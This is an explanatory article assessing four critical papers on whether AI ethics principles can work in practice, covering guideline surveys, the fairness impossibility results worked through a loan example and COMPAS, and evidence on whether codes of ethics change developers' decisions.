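# Critiques that AI ethics principles cannot work in practice

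## AI ethics principles and what four critical papers claim

An AI ethics principle is a short, general statement of a value that artificial intelligence (AI) should respect, such as fairness, privacy or transparency. A guideline is a document that sets out several principles, sometimes with more detailed requirements. Guidelines for the members of one profession or the staff of one company are usually called codes of ethics. Since about 2016, governments, companies, universities and professional associations have published scores of guidelines for AI. Most are soft law, so a company can ignore them without breaking a statute.

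Scholars soon objected that these documents do little to change how people build and use AI. Four papers published between 2019 and 2022 argue this at length, but they disagree about how little the principles do and whether they could ever do more.

### Three guidelines

Google published its AI principles in 2018 as a brief list. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2020) counted 882 words and six ethical issues in the list.

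The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, followed on 22 May 2019. Its 36 member countries and six others, including Brazil and Argentina, adopted what the OECD called the first intergovernmental standard on AI (Morley, Floridi and colleagues, 2019, *From What to How*). The standard set out five recommendations to policymakers and five principles: inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; human-centred values and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The OECD has since revised the principles, according to *OECD AI Principles (May 2024 update)*, an entry in AGORA, a catalogue of AI policy documents. It now lists "human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy" as one of them.

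The European Union's guidelines are more detailed. An expert group appointed by the European Commission presented them on 8 April 2019, after a first draft had drawn more than 500 comments. They call for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The ethical part has four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability), from which the group derived seven requirements. Explicability, for instance, leads to a requirement that developers document the data and processes behind a system's decisions. The last chapter contains a checklist, mainly for people who develop and deploy AI, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. A criticism of Google's 882 words may therefore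 not apply equally well to every guideline.

### How far the guidelines agree

The largest early survey came from Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*. They searched the web and existing collections until 23 April 2019 and included 84 documents, accepting five European languages. Private companies had issued 19 of them and government agencies 18. Two researchers then labelled every passage about an ethical principle and sorted the labels into eleven groups.

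| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Some of the ideas counted under it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, disclosure, communication |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | equality, absence of bias, diversity, access, redress |
| Non-maleficence (doing no harm) | 60 | safety, security, precaution |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability |
| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information |
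| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 | well-being, peace, the common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | consent, choice, self-determination |
| Trust | 28 | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | social security, cohesion |

Five principles appear in more than half of the documents, and none appears in all of them. Jobin and colleagues describe an emerging convergence, but that word may overstate the agreement. As the right-hand column shows, the 68 documents counted under justice and fairness can include one that recommends a right of appeal and another that recommends more varied training data.

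Within each group, the researchers found wide disagreement about what the principle means, why it matters, whom it concerns and how to carry it out. Transparency is the most popular principle, yet the documents differ over whether developers should disclose the source code, the use of data, the system's limitations or who is responsible for the system. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations tend to propose audits, while companies tend to propose technical solutions. Few documents define responsibility, and they differ over whether to assign it to developers, designers, institutions or a whole industry. Some demands also conflict. Larger and more diverse datasets may reduce bias, but collecting them is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their own data.

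In the later dispute, defenders of principles can cite the 73 documents in Jobin and colleagues' survey that mention transparency and the 68 that mention justice, while critics can cite its finding that it was unclear which principle should take priority in a conflict or who should enforce any of them.

### Principlism and the fifth principle

Much of the shared vocabulary comes from medical ethics, including principlism, the approach of reasoning from a few general principles that people specify and balance case by case. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set it out in 1979 in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, with four principles: respect for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. None of the four is absolute, and they have no fixed ranking (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Theory and Bioethics*).

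Shea (2020), in *Forty Years of the Four Principles*, describes two ways of applying principlism's principles. Specifying gives a principle more definite content, and balancing decides how much weight each principle has when they conflict. If a patient refuses a transfusion that would save her life, specifying turns "respect autonomy" into something like "do not treat a competent adult who has refused after hearing the risks". Balancing settles whether that rule outweighs the doctor's duty to do her good. Shea thinks principlism is probably the most popular approach in biomedical ethics, but he also criticises it. He argues that nobody can say what counts as a benefit or a harm without some theory of what is good for people, and that principlism supplies none. So even in biomedical ethics, the method leaves much to the judgement of whoever applies it.

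Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, applied the four principles to AI. They started from 47 principles in six prominent documents, including the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, the Montreal Declaration and a report by a UK House of Lords committee. Nearly everything fitted under the four medical headings. The exception was a recurring demand that people be able to understand AI systems and hold someone to account for them, so Floridi and Cowls added a fifth principle, explicability. It covers both intelligibility (how a system works) and accountability (who is responsible for the way it works). Floridi, Cowls and colleagues had already presented a synthesis of five principles in *AI4People* (2018).

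Explicability is meant to support the other four principles. Nobody can tell whether a system does good or harm without some understanding of what it does. A person who hands a decision to a machine needs to know how the machine would decide, and a victim of injustice needs to know whom to hold accountable.

Floridi and Cowls acknowledge that the match between the six documents and the five principles is partly verbal. "Justice" covers the Montreal Declaration's goal of eliminating discrimination, the Asilomar principles' goal of shared prosperity, and a European ethics group's goal of defending mutual assistance in social insurance and healthcare. All six documents came from Western liberal democracies or from initiatives with a global scope, but Morley and colleagues found that a Chinese list, the Beijing AI Principles, closely resembles the five principles. It was published three days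 after the OECD's list. They still call the consensus fragile, because the terms vary from list to list and nothing prevents a country or company from switching to another set when that suits it better.

### What the guidelines leave out

Hagendorff examined 22 AI ethics guidelines to see which issues they cover and which they miss. He searched academic databases and the web, followed up references, and checked his results against the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch's inventory, which yielded three more documents. He excluded documents that were more than five years old or confined to one aspect of AI, and most that were purely national in scope, though he kept those of the EU, the United States and China. He kept only a few well-known company policies, such as Google's and Microsoft's.

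Privacy and fairness each appear in 18 of the 22 guidelines, accountability in 17, and transparency, safety and the common good in 16 each. Only three guidelines discuss the protection of whistleblowers, and two discuss the hidden social and environmental costs of AI, such as badly paid data labelling and energy use. Hardly any deal with political abuse through propaganda or deepfakes, and none mentions corporate funding of university research on AI. Hagendorff noticed that the most common topics are those for which engineers have or can develop technical fixes, yet only two of the guidelines contain any technical explanation.

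The exact figures are less reliable than the overall pattern. Hagendorff acknowledges that his selection leans towards Western and Northern documents and excludes everything not written in English. Four of the 22 documents are annual reports by the AI Now Institute, and two more are successive versions of one text by the engineers' association IEEE. His scoring also favours short documents. He credited a long document with an issue only if it discussed the issue in at least a paragraph, while a very short one only had to mention it. As a result, Microsoft's 75-word document is credited with six issues and the EU's 16,546-word document with nine.

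One of the omissions he lists looks doubtful. He writes that the guidelines do not discuss artificial general intelligence, which he considered purely speculative, but his sample includes the Asilomar principles, and Floridi and Cowls report that these warn about AI that recursively improves itself. His counts also do not independently confirm the larger survey, because many of the same documents appear in both. Still, the gap between 18 and two is too wide for these problems to explain. Principles that a company can easily endorse appear far more often than those that would expose its suppliers or protect its dissenters.

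### Four papers and how much each claims

A list with gaps can still do some good, but the four papers disagree about whether these lists do any.

*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) makes the most modest claim of the four papers, which is the one in its title. Mittelstadt compares AI development with medicine, the field where principles have had the most influence, and finds that AI development lacks the conditions that made this influence possible: common aims and fiduciary duties (legal duties to act in another person's best interests, as a doctor must for a patient), a professional history with settled norms, proven methods for translating principles into practice, and robust legal and professional accountability.

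That is an argument that principles are not enough, so they could still be useful or even necessary. Mittelstadt grants that they can focus public debate and raise awareness. He also says the principled approach would count as a success if AI ethics led to a unified regulatory framework that gave developers clear fiduciary duties towards users and the people whose data they process. He would have no reason to describe success if he believed that principles could never work.

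Hagendorff asks whether guidelines have an actual impact on human decision-making in AI and answers, "No, most often not." This claim is stronger than Mittelstadt's thesis because it concerns what happens and not just what principles can guarantee, though "most often" allows for exceptions. He treats the question mainly from a theoretical perspective, with support from one experiment in which a professional code of ethics made no measurable difference to software developers' answers. He also reports great progress on techniques for privacy, fairness and explainability. His remedies include more technical detail, the cultivation of moral character among developers, binding law and independent audits, and they suggest that he thinks AI ethics can be repaired.

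Morley and colleagues reviewed the tools and methods available to developers who want to apply ethical principles. They call the gap between principles and practice large but say that closing it is "not impossible". They argue that people who think ethical machine learning cannot exist confuse the way things are with the way things can be. This argument works against anyone who infers impossibility from the present record alone, but it would not work against someone who had shown that the obstacles are permanent.

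Luciano Floridi, who helped construct the five-principle framework, co-wrote this paper, which treats a shared set of principles as a necessary building block. The paper argues that the field still lacks a way to put those principles into practice.

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, calls AI ethical principles useless and the turn towards them "a dangerous distraction". He argues that the principles are meaningless, because their key terms are contested or incoherent; isolated, because the industry and the universities that supply its engineers largely ignore ethics; and toothless, because breaking them has no consequences. He considers them dangerous because the money and expertise spent on them could have gone to something better. He would rather see work on the wider systems of power in which AI operates, and narrower work on accuracy, auditing and documentation.

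Munn offers no new data. He builds on earlier literature, including Mittelstadt on vagueness and Hagendorff on the lack of enforcement, but draws a harsher conclusion than either, mainly because he assumes a "zero-sum world" in which time spent on principles is taken from better work. He does not quantify the resources spent on principles or show where they would otherwise have gone. One of the remedies he recommends also relies on principles, since it is an auditing framework that developers use to check how well their work matches their own organisation's principles.

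Of the four, only Munn comes close to saying that AI ethics principles cannot work. Even he wavers between "useless" and "largely useless", and he describes putting them into practice as "difficult or even impossible". Mittelstadt argues that the principles are not enough, Hagendorff that they mostly have no effect, and Morley and colleagues that they have not yet been put into practice but could be. Evidence for any of these three positions does not by itself support Munn's.

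### Where a principle can fail

All four papers concern the principle-practice gap, the difference between the values in AI ethics guidelines and what developers and companies do. Putting a principle into practice takes three steps. One example of such a principle is a bank's promise that its loan-scoring software will be fair.

The first step is translation. Someone must decide what fairness requires of this software, for example equal approval rates for men and women or equal error rates, and write that down precisely enough for another person to check. The second is uptake. The developers have to know about the requirement, care about it, and have the time and authority to act on it when a deadline approaches. The third is enforcement. Somebody outside the team must be able to find out whether the bank kept its promise and penalise it if it didn't. Munn's three adjectives correspond roughly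 to failures at these three steps. Each step can fail on its own. For example, developers may never read a precise requirement, or they may work conscientiously towards a goal that nobody has defined.

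## Turning an abstract principle into a design decision

A bank that has promised fair loan-scoring software still has to tell its developers what to build. Mittelstadt describes this step as translating a high-level principle into mid-level norms and then into low-level requirements. At the bank, the principle is fairness. A mid-level norm might be that people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. A low-level requirement might be that the share of applicants who would repay but are refused by the software can differ by at most two percentage points between groups, measured on last year's applications.

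### Why agreement on a principle does not carry over

Nobody can deduce the norm from the principle, or the requirement from the norm. Someone who accepts fairness may prefer a different norm, such as that the same score should mean the same risk of default in every group. Someone who accepts the norm may still think that two percentage points is too lax, or that last year's applications are the wrong test. Mittelstadt argues that people make a value judgement at every stage that depends on the technology, its use and local norms. Each stage therefore needs its own justification. Jobin and colleagues found broad agreement among guidelines, which supports the word "fairness" but gives little support to a limit of two percentage points.

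Medicine faces the same gap, but ethics committees, professional boards and licensing bodies work to close it by assessing hard cases and revising their rules over time. According to Mittelstadt, doctors seldom reason directly from the four principles and rely more on hospital policies and precedents. AI developers can use methods for bringing values into design, such as value-sensitive design, in which designers identify the people a product affects and the values at stake for them. But researchers have mostly tried these methods in universities. The methods also help people organise a discussion, but they don't show how far the finished product reflects any particular value.

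Many terms in AI guidelines also name what the philosopher W. B. Gallie, in the 1950s, called essentially contested concepts. Reasonable people dispute what these concepts mean because they hold different moral or political views, so more information about a case will not necessarily settle the dispute. Two committee members can both sign "AI should be fair" and not discover that they disagree until someone has to write the requirement. Mittelstadt grants that this looseness usefully lets people adapt a principle to its context, but he worries that it also hides principled disagreement, so that people mistake a compromise over wording for a consensus about what to do.

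### Four readings of "fair"

Suppose the bank's software flags the applicants it predicts will default, and the bank refuses them all. The figures below are made up, with default rates far above any real bank's, to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Defaulters flagged | 400 | 160 |
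| Repayers flagged by mistake | 100 | 40 |
| Share of defaulters flagged | 80% | 80% |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 80% |
| Share of repayers flagged by mistake | 20% | 5% |
| Share of all applicants flagged | 50% | 20% |

The bank, an applicant and a campaigner can each judge the software by a different defensible reading of "fair". The bank can call its software fair because its flags are equally reliable in both groups and catch the same share of defaulters in each. An applicant in Group A who would have repaid can answer that she was four times as likely to be refused by mistake as a similar applicant in Group B. A campaigner for equal access to credit can object that the bank turns away half of Group A and only a fifth of Group B.

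Better engineering will rarely remove this conflict, as Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed for yes-or-no flags. Call the share of a group that has the property in question its base rate, *p*. Let PPV be the share of flags that are right, and FNR the share of people with the property whom the software misses. The software then correctly flags a fraction *p*(1 − FNR) of the group. Every correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, which in the example means one wrong flag for every four right ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the people without the property gives the false positive rate (FPR):

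$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

For Group A this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, and for Group B it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%. Only the first factor differs, and it depends only on the base rate. So when base rates differ, software that catches some defaulters but also wrongly flags some non-defaulters cannot equalise all three rates.

The bank could still equalise the false positive rates. For example, it could flag more people in Group B until it mistakenly refuses 20% of the group's repayers, or 160 people. If the software still catches 160 defaulters there, only half its flags in Group B are right. The bank would then have refused 120 more creditworthy people without helping anyone in Group A. It could instead flag fewer people in Group A, but then it would normally miss more defaulters.

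Chouldechova's real case was COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high risk. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Both statements were broadly correct. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Given those rates, a label that was equally reliable for both groups and caught the same share of reoffenders in each would have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants.

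*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for tools that estimate each person's probability of having some property. It sets three conditions: a score should mean the same risk in both groups, people who have the property should receive the same average score in both, and so should people who lack it. A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, and it can come close only if one of those cases nearly holds. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to human judges. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend which condition to give up.

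The bank cannot decide that from statistics alone, because the answer depends partly on what happens to the people it flags. If it refuses them a loan, the people flagged by mistake are harmed, whereas if it offers them free debt advice, the people it misses lose out. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, and her analysis covers only uses in which a high-risk label brings a stricter penalty.

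### Are the principles meaningless?

Munn draws a much stronger conclusion from this kind of disagreement, arguing that terms such as "beneficence" and "justice" are so flexible that a company can define them to fit a product it has already designed. Under the Montreal Declaration, for example, AI should promote the well-being of all sentient creatures, yet the computing behind AI adds to carbon emissions that harm many of them. "Sustainability" is loose enough for the oil and gas industry to use the term to promote its own AI.

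These examples show that the terms permit a lot, but calling them "meaningless" goes too far. If the bank refused every applicant in Group B and changed nothing for Group A, it would fail all four readings of fairness in the table. A contested principle can still rule out some designs, but it doesn't settle which of the remaining designs to use, and most of a developer's decisions are between those.

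Munn also draws on Krijger's *Enter the metrics* (2021), which separates two tensions that arise when an organisation puts principles into practice. The first is between principles. For example, the bank may need to record applicants' ethnicity to check its error rates by ethnicity, which puts fairness in conflict with privacy. The second arises within a single principle when someone has to give it a technical form, as with the four readings of "fair". A ranking of principles, even if everyone accepted one, would help only with the conflict between fairness and privacy. The bank would still have to decide which error rates to equalise.

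Munn's complaint about Hagendorff is less fair. He quotes Hagendorff's remark that privacy and fairness are among the issues for which "technical fixes can be or have already been developed", and is stunned that anyone could dismiss such questions as "resolved", a word Hagendorff does not use in the passage. Hagendorff is explaining why some principles appear in so many guidelines, and he later criticises the habit of treating AI systems as isolated objects that experts can optimise. He also argues that privacy techniques have improved alongside the rise of what he calls a "post-privacy society", in which companies collect ever more personal data. Munn does have a point about Hagendorff's claim that values such as justice and privacy are "most easily operationalized mathematically". The impossibility results show that it is hard to choose a formula for fairness, even though writing one down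 is easy.

Defenders of guidelines reply that vagueness can be useful. If no single measure of fairness suits every case, a guideline that required one would often be wrong. A broad principle can name the value, while a more detailed requirement forces developers to choose a measure and disclose it. One set of guidelines contains more than 70 such requirements. Requirement 41, for example, is that developers balance explainability against performance according to the setting. Accuracy may matter more in healthcare and explainability more in policing, while recruitment needs both.

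The defenders also reject Munn's view that principles may be impossible to operationalise. They argue that a guideline only has to be clear enough for a person to tell whether a developer has met it, and that it does not have to contain a technical design.

This answers the charge of meaninglessness well, but it settles less than it seems to. An inspector can check that the bank chose and published a measure of fairness, but she cannot check in the same way that it balanced its aims "appropriately", as it must under Requirement 41, because that word brings back the original disagreement. The reply also leaves the choice with the developer or user of the system, who may bear the cost of a stricter choice. Disclosure lets customers avoid a product whose trade-offs they dislike, but a loan applicant assessed by the software may have no other bank to turn to.

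### What tools developers had

Developers encounter many of these choices through tools such as software, checklists and procedures. For their review, Morley and colleagues searched academic databases and Google in February 2019 and followed new results until mid-July. They kept 425 of more than 1,000 results, based on whether each was relevant, whether a developer could act on it, and whether it applied across industries. They then drew up a grid with the five principles of Floridi and Cowls as rows and seven stages of development as columns, and looked for tools to fill its 35 boxes.

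To do this, they had to translate the principles into requirements themselves. Following the EU guidelines, they broke non-maleficence (doing no harm) into requirements such as security, accuracy, a fallback plan, data protection and attention to people's physical and mental well-being. They published this row of the grid as a worked example.

| Stage | Tool for non-maleficence |
|---|---|
| Business case | Seven principles of "privacy by design" |
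| Design | A step-by-step privacy impact assessment |
| Training data | Code that removes data a program does not need |
| Building | A tutorial on making models resist deliberate attacks |
| Testing | A method for verifying that an autonomous agent never knowingly chooses an unsafe action |
| Deployment | Questions for policy and legal advocates to ask about a public system |
| Monitoring | A privacy audit |

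Four of the seven entries concern privacy. The row is only an illustration, but it shows how a principle can narrow when it is turned into tools. A developer who used all seven would know a lot about data protection but much less about whether the system harms anyone's health. The deployment entry is for outsiders rather than developers, and helps them question a public authority that wants to buy a system.

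Morley and colleagues found more tools for explicability at the testing stage than for any other combination of principle and stage. Most of these are statistical methods, such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. One reason there are so many is that explaining an output looks like a problem mathematics can solve. Another is that explicability supports the other four principles, so work on it seems to serve them all. But Morley and colleagues doubt that these methods give the people affected a meaningful explanation. Tools for beneficence, by contrast, are concentrated in the planning stages, so a team may include a good intention in the business case but lose it by the time the system goes live.

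They also found that the tools focus on protecting individuals and neglect groups. Few offer a meaningful way to assess a system's effect on a person, and even fewer offer one for its effect on society. Even a tool meant for individuals can mislead them. For example, a counterfactual explanation tells someone what would have changed a decision, such as a higher income. If a lender refused a woman a mortgage because of her sex, it could truthfully tell her that a higher income would have changed the outcome, without mentioning the real reason.

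Finally, most of the tools were hard to use because they came with little guidance. Even those with open-source code often had limited documentation and required considerable skill. Hardly anyone had tested the tools in real projects, so nobody could say what counted as success. The review is good evidence that translating principles into practice had barely begun by 2019. But it left out tools made for a single industry and probably missed many that companies keep private, and it covers only what existed at the time, so it is weak evidence about how far this work can go.

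Morley and colleagues suggest that fairness is a matter of degree, so one algorithm can be fairer than another though none is absolutely fair. That would give developers a modest goal, but it is of limited use in the loan example. If the bank lowers the false positive rate in Group A and misses more defaulters there, the new version is fairer by one measure and less fair by another. A developer needs to know which measure counts before she can say whether the change made the algorithm fairer.

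### Who should make the choice

In a later paper, *Ethics as a Service* (2021), Morley, Floridi and four others warned that developers translating a principle into a design may pick whichever tool fits the most convenient reading of it, even if society prefers another reading. Their proposal, as Munn summarises it, combines an independent ethics board, a collaboratively written code, and the developers themselves.

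Defence ministries have already had trouble turning ethical principles into design decisions. In *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024) examined guidance from the United States and Australia that is meant to help with this. The US Defense Innovation Unit's guidance includes the question of whether a team has identified its stakeholders, but gives no criteria for deciding who counts as one. Engineers and officials who may have no training in ethics must then make that value judgement. Blanchard and colleagues also expect an organisation that uses only numerical measures to produce superficial compliance.

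Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024), in *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices*, argue that researchers moved straight from principles to tools without first interpreting the principles. They would assign that interpretation to a board of experts and representatives of civil society, technology suppliers and the defence institution adopting the principles. The board as a whole would be independent of that institution. It would first divide a system's life into stages, then write requirements for each stage, and finally decide which principle prevails under which conditions. It might accept less transparency from a supplier of logistics software than from a supplier of weapons software, because the same gap in responsibility would do more damage in combat.

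Taddeo and colleagues illustrate the method with the UK Ministry of Defence's principles, but they made up the resulting requirements themselves and did not test the method with a real board. The method relies on the board's members to reach terms they can all accept as fair through discussion. If the disagreement is as deep as Mittelstadt thinks, discussion may not be enough. The board's advantage is that developers would no longer decide what a principle means by themselves, and the institution's representatives would have to argue their case before outsiders.

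*A Rossian Method for Applying Principles in AI* (Andes, Lau, Rockwell and colleagues, 2024) tries to connect principles to design decisions using the philosopher W. D. Ross's idea of prima facie duties. Such a duty binds unless a weightier one overrides it in the case at hand. This explains how a principle can be binding and still give way, but, like the balancing in medical ethics, it leaves the weighing to whoever decides the case. The paper also proposes separating explicability from accountability to make both easier to apply.

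### Datasheets and case studies

Hagendorff's remedy is for part of ethics to become "microethics", which deals with how people collect data, select training sets and design algorithms. His example is *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), in which Timnit Gebru and her colleagues propose that a standard document accompany every training dataset. It would record why someone created the dataset, what it contains, and how they collected and processed it. A developer at the bank could learn from such a sheet that the data covers only people the bank approved, so it reveals little about those it turned away.

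A datasheet meets the defenders' test, since anyone can check whether it exists and answers the questions. Munn, who calls the principles useless, praises the proposal for datasheets. But datasheets work so well partly because they describe what is in the data and leave the developer to decide the contested question of which error rates to equalise. Hagendorff himself calls such work an exception, and asks for technical detail only where someone can reasonably supply it.

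Mittelstadt proposes developing the missing norms from cases. He wants researchers from several disciplines to study AI systems that companies use, specify the principles for each one, and record the results as precedents for the next. For example, published decisions about loan software would show how lenders had interpreted fairness, why, and with what effects. He warns against leaving this work to engineers alone, because people who need a computable definition tend to simplify the concept until it fits. He also expects some disagreements to persist despite further study, and sees that as a sign that people are taking the ethics seriously. His plan depends on access to commercial development, which companies mostly keep closed to outside researchers.

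## Whether codes of ethics change what developers do

If the bank sets a written limit on wrongful refusals, its developers still have to keep to it when a deadline is close or a manager wants the product sooner. Critics of AI ethics principles doubt that a code of ethics makes developers more likely to do so, and Hagendorff, Mittelstadt and Munn all cite the same experiment as evidence.

### The ACM experiment

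The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body for computing, adopted its first code of ethics in 1972 and updated it in 2018. It intends the code to be a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether it is in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They asked 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience what they would do in 11 short scenarios.

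Most of the vignettes came from dilemmas that programmers had posted on an online forum. One resembled the case of an engineer at the self-driving car company Waymo who took its code home before joining a competitor. Another resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's software cut a car's emissions only when it detected an inspection.

Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the control group only that the backbone was "strong ethical standards". For each vignette, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

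McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any vignette, for students or professionals. The table gives the professionals' answers to five of the 11 vignettes. The first action is the questionable one in the Waymo and Volkswagen vignettes, but may not be in the others.

| Vignette | Chose the first action, code shown (49 people) | Chose the first action, control group (56 people) |
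|---|---|---|
| Taking data home (Waymo) | 10% | 11% |
| Writing software that cheats a test (Volkswagen) | 43% | 38% |
| Collecting user data | 31% | 39% |
| Responsibility to report | 71% | 59% |
| Intellectual property | 71% | 50% |

### From "no significant difference" to "almost zero"

According to Hagendorff, the main finding is that the effectiveness of guidelines or ethical codes "is almost zero", but that doesn't follow from a non-significant result. Such a result means that the researchers could not distinguish an effect from chance. It is good evidence that any effect is tiny only if the study was large enough to detect a modest one.

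A rough calculation suggests that it was not. Suppose the professionals had given simple yes-or-no answers, and about half had said yes. The smallest difference that a study with groups of 49 and 56 would detect four times out of five, using the usual 5% threshold for significance, is

$$(1.96 + 0.84) \times \sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{49} + \tfrac{1}{56}\right)} \approx 0.27$$

or 27 percentage points. The code would have had to move the share choosing an action from about 50% to 77% before the study could reliably notice. For the students, in groups of 29 and 34, the figure is about 35 points. These numbers are only an illustration. The real questionnaire had a third answer, the researchers used a test based on ranks, and they corrected for running a separate test on each vignette, which makes a modest effect even harder to detect. On vignettes where nearly everybody agreed,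 a smaller difference would have been enough.

The largest gap among the professionals was 21 points, on the intellectual property vignette. Tested alone, it would have been significant at the 5% level (*p* of about 0.02). But among 11 vignettes, one gap of that size can easily arise by chance, so McNamara and colleagues were right not to count it, and right to warn that a larger sample might yield significant results. The experiment makes a large effect across all the vignettes unlikely, but it does not rule out an effect of five or ten points, which could matter a lot across a whole profession.

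The control group also makes the result harder to interpret. The researchers had told those participants about the company's strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared the ACM code with a general reminder to be ethical, and both might have had some effect. The researchers also preferred vignettes that had divided people in a pilot study, because people don't need a code to make easy choices. But a short, general code may help least with hard choices.

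Later summaries also present questionnaire answers as if they were conduct at work. Mittelstadt writes that the code has little effect on developers' "day-to-day decision-making", and Munn writes that developers "did not alter their established ways of working". McNamara and colleagues did not observe anyone at work, and they list their reliance on stated intentions as a limitation. Emerson Murphy-Hill, one of the three, told NC State (2018), his university, that they "were unable to find any effect", and the data support no stronger claim.

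The answers are still worrying. Of the 105 professionals, 100 thought ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation, yet 42 chose to write the software that cheats the test. Those 42 included 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code of ethics.

### Codes of ethics outside computing

Researchers have studied codes in other occupations for decades, with mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies that found fewer unethical decisions where there was a code, and two that found no significant effect. Mittelstadt is gloomier, and says that studies outside computing reported results similar to the ACM experiment's. One of the studies he cites for this, a 1996 paper by McCabe, Treviño and Butterfield, is among the six that McNamara and colleagues list as favourable.

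In the meta-analysis *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (2010), Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño pooled research on unethical decisions at work, covering individuals, the moral issues they faced and their organisations. The mere existence of a code had no detectable effect on unethical behaviour, even though pooling studies can reveal effects that a single small study would miss. Mittelstadt, who relies on this result, adds that a code has an effect only when an organisation embeds it in its culture and actively enforces it.

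This is better evidence for the critics than McNamara's ACM experiment, though it concerns workers in general and not AI developers. Kish-Gephart and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that several of the factors they examined predicted behaviour better than they predicted intentions. McNamara's experiment recorded only intentions, so it may understate some influences on behaviour.

A second meta-analysis, Schell-Busey's *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime* (2009), found that codes had a positive and significant effect on ethical decisions and behaviour, as did enforcement and support from top management. The two analyses reached different conclusions about whether a code has any effect by itself, but both found that enforcement helps. The finding on enforcement still calls for some caution, because the meta-analytic evidence for it comes from a limited number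 of studies, according to *Good apples in good barrels*, a paper on code enforcement and personality.

A code's effect may depend on what it says and how a company uses it. Kaptein's *Toward Effective Codes* (2011) examined a code's content, how often and how well a company communicates it, and whether senior and local managers embed it in the organisation. Together with the existence of a code, these factors accounted for 32% of the variation in observed unethical behaviour. This correlation may partly reflect that well-run companies both communicate their codes and have fewer scandals. Still, it suggests that reading the ACM code once in an imaginary company, with no colleagues or managers to reinforce it, is a poor test of what a code can do.

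### What AI developers told interviewers

Most of the people in these studies were not building AI. In *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019) studied companies that were building it. According to Munn's summary of their interviews at five companies, all the participants agreed that ethics was important but answered no when asked whether their AI development practices took ethics into account. Munn also quotes a later study of software startups by the same group, which concluded that there was a "complete ignorance of ethical consideration in AI endeavors".

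The unanimous "no" has more than one possible explanation. Developers may not care enough to act, or they may care but not know what to do. A related case study, *Implementing Ethics in AI* (Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson, 2019), gives some support to the second explanation. According to slides from the University of Jyväskylä (2019), where the three worked, developers did not address ethical issues formally and had no tools or methods for analysing them. If so, developers fail to apply ethics principles partly because nobody has turned the principles into requirements they can follow.

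Five companies are also too few to represent an industry. Vakkuri and colleagues released both papers in June 2019, two months after the EU's guidelines and one month after the OECD's principles, so the interviews describe how developers worked before those documents had much chance to influence them. They are good evidence that a gap existed at the outset but reveal little about whether guidelines have narrowed it since.

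### A profession without a history

Mittelstadt gives a reason to expect developers to be slow to adopt even clear requirements. Medicine built up its norms over centuries, often after disasters. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, focused on professional conduct and a paternalistic duty to do patients good. Nazi doctors' experiments led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947. Abuses in American research, including the Tuskegee syphilis study, led to the National Research Act of 1974 and the Belmont Report of 1978. Over this period, respect for patients' own choices grew. As a result, doctors today inherit a detailed understanding of what a good doctor does, and their colleagues share it.

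AI developers have no equivalent. They come from many disciplines with different habits and obligations, and they build systems for fields as different as insurance and criminal justice. The codes of the ACM and the engineers' association IEEE are short and theoretical compared with medical codes. Developers may also never see the results of their decisions. A surgeon usually learns what happened to the patient, but a developer at the bank is unlikely to meet an applicant whom the software wrongly refused. Mittelstadt cites research finding that people are more likely to act unethically the further they are from potential victims. And because large teams build these systems, it is hard to trace a harm to one person's choice.

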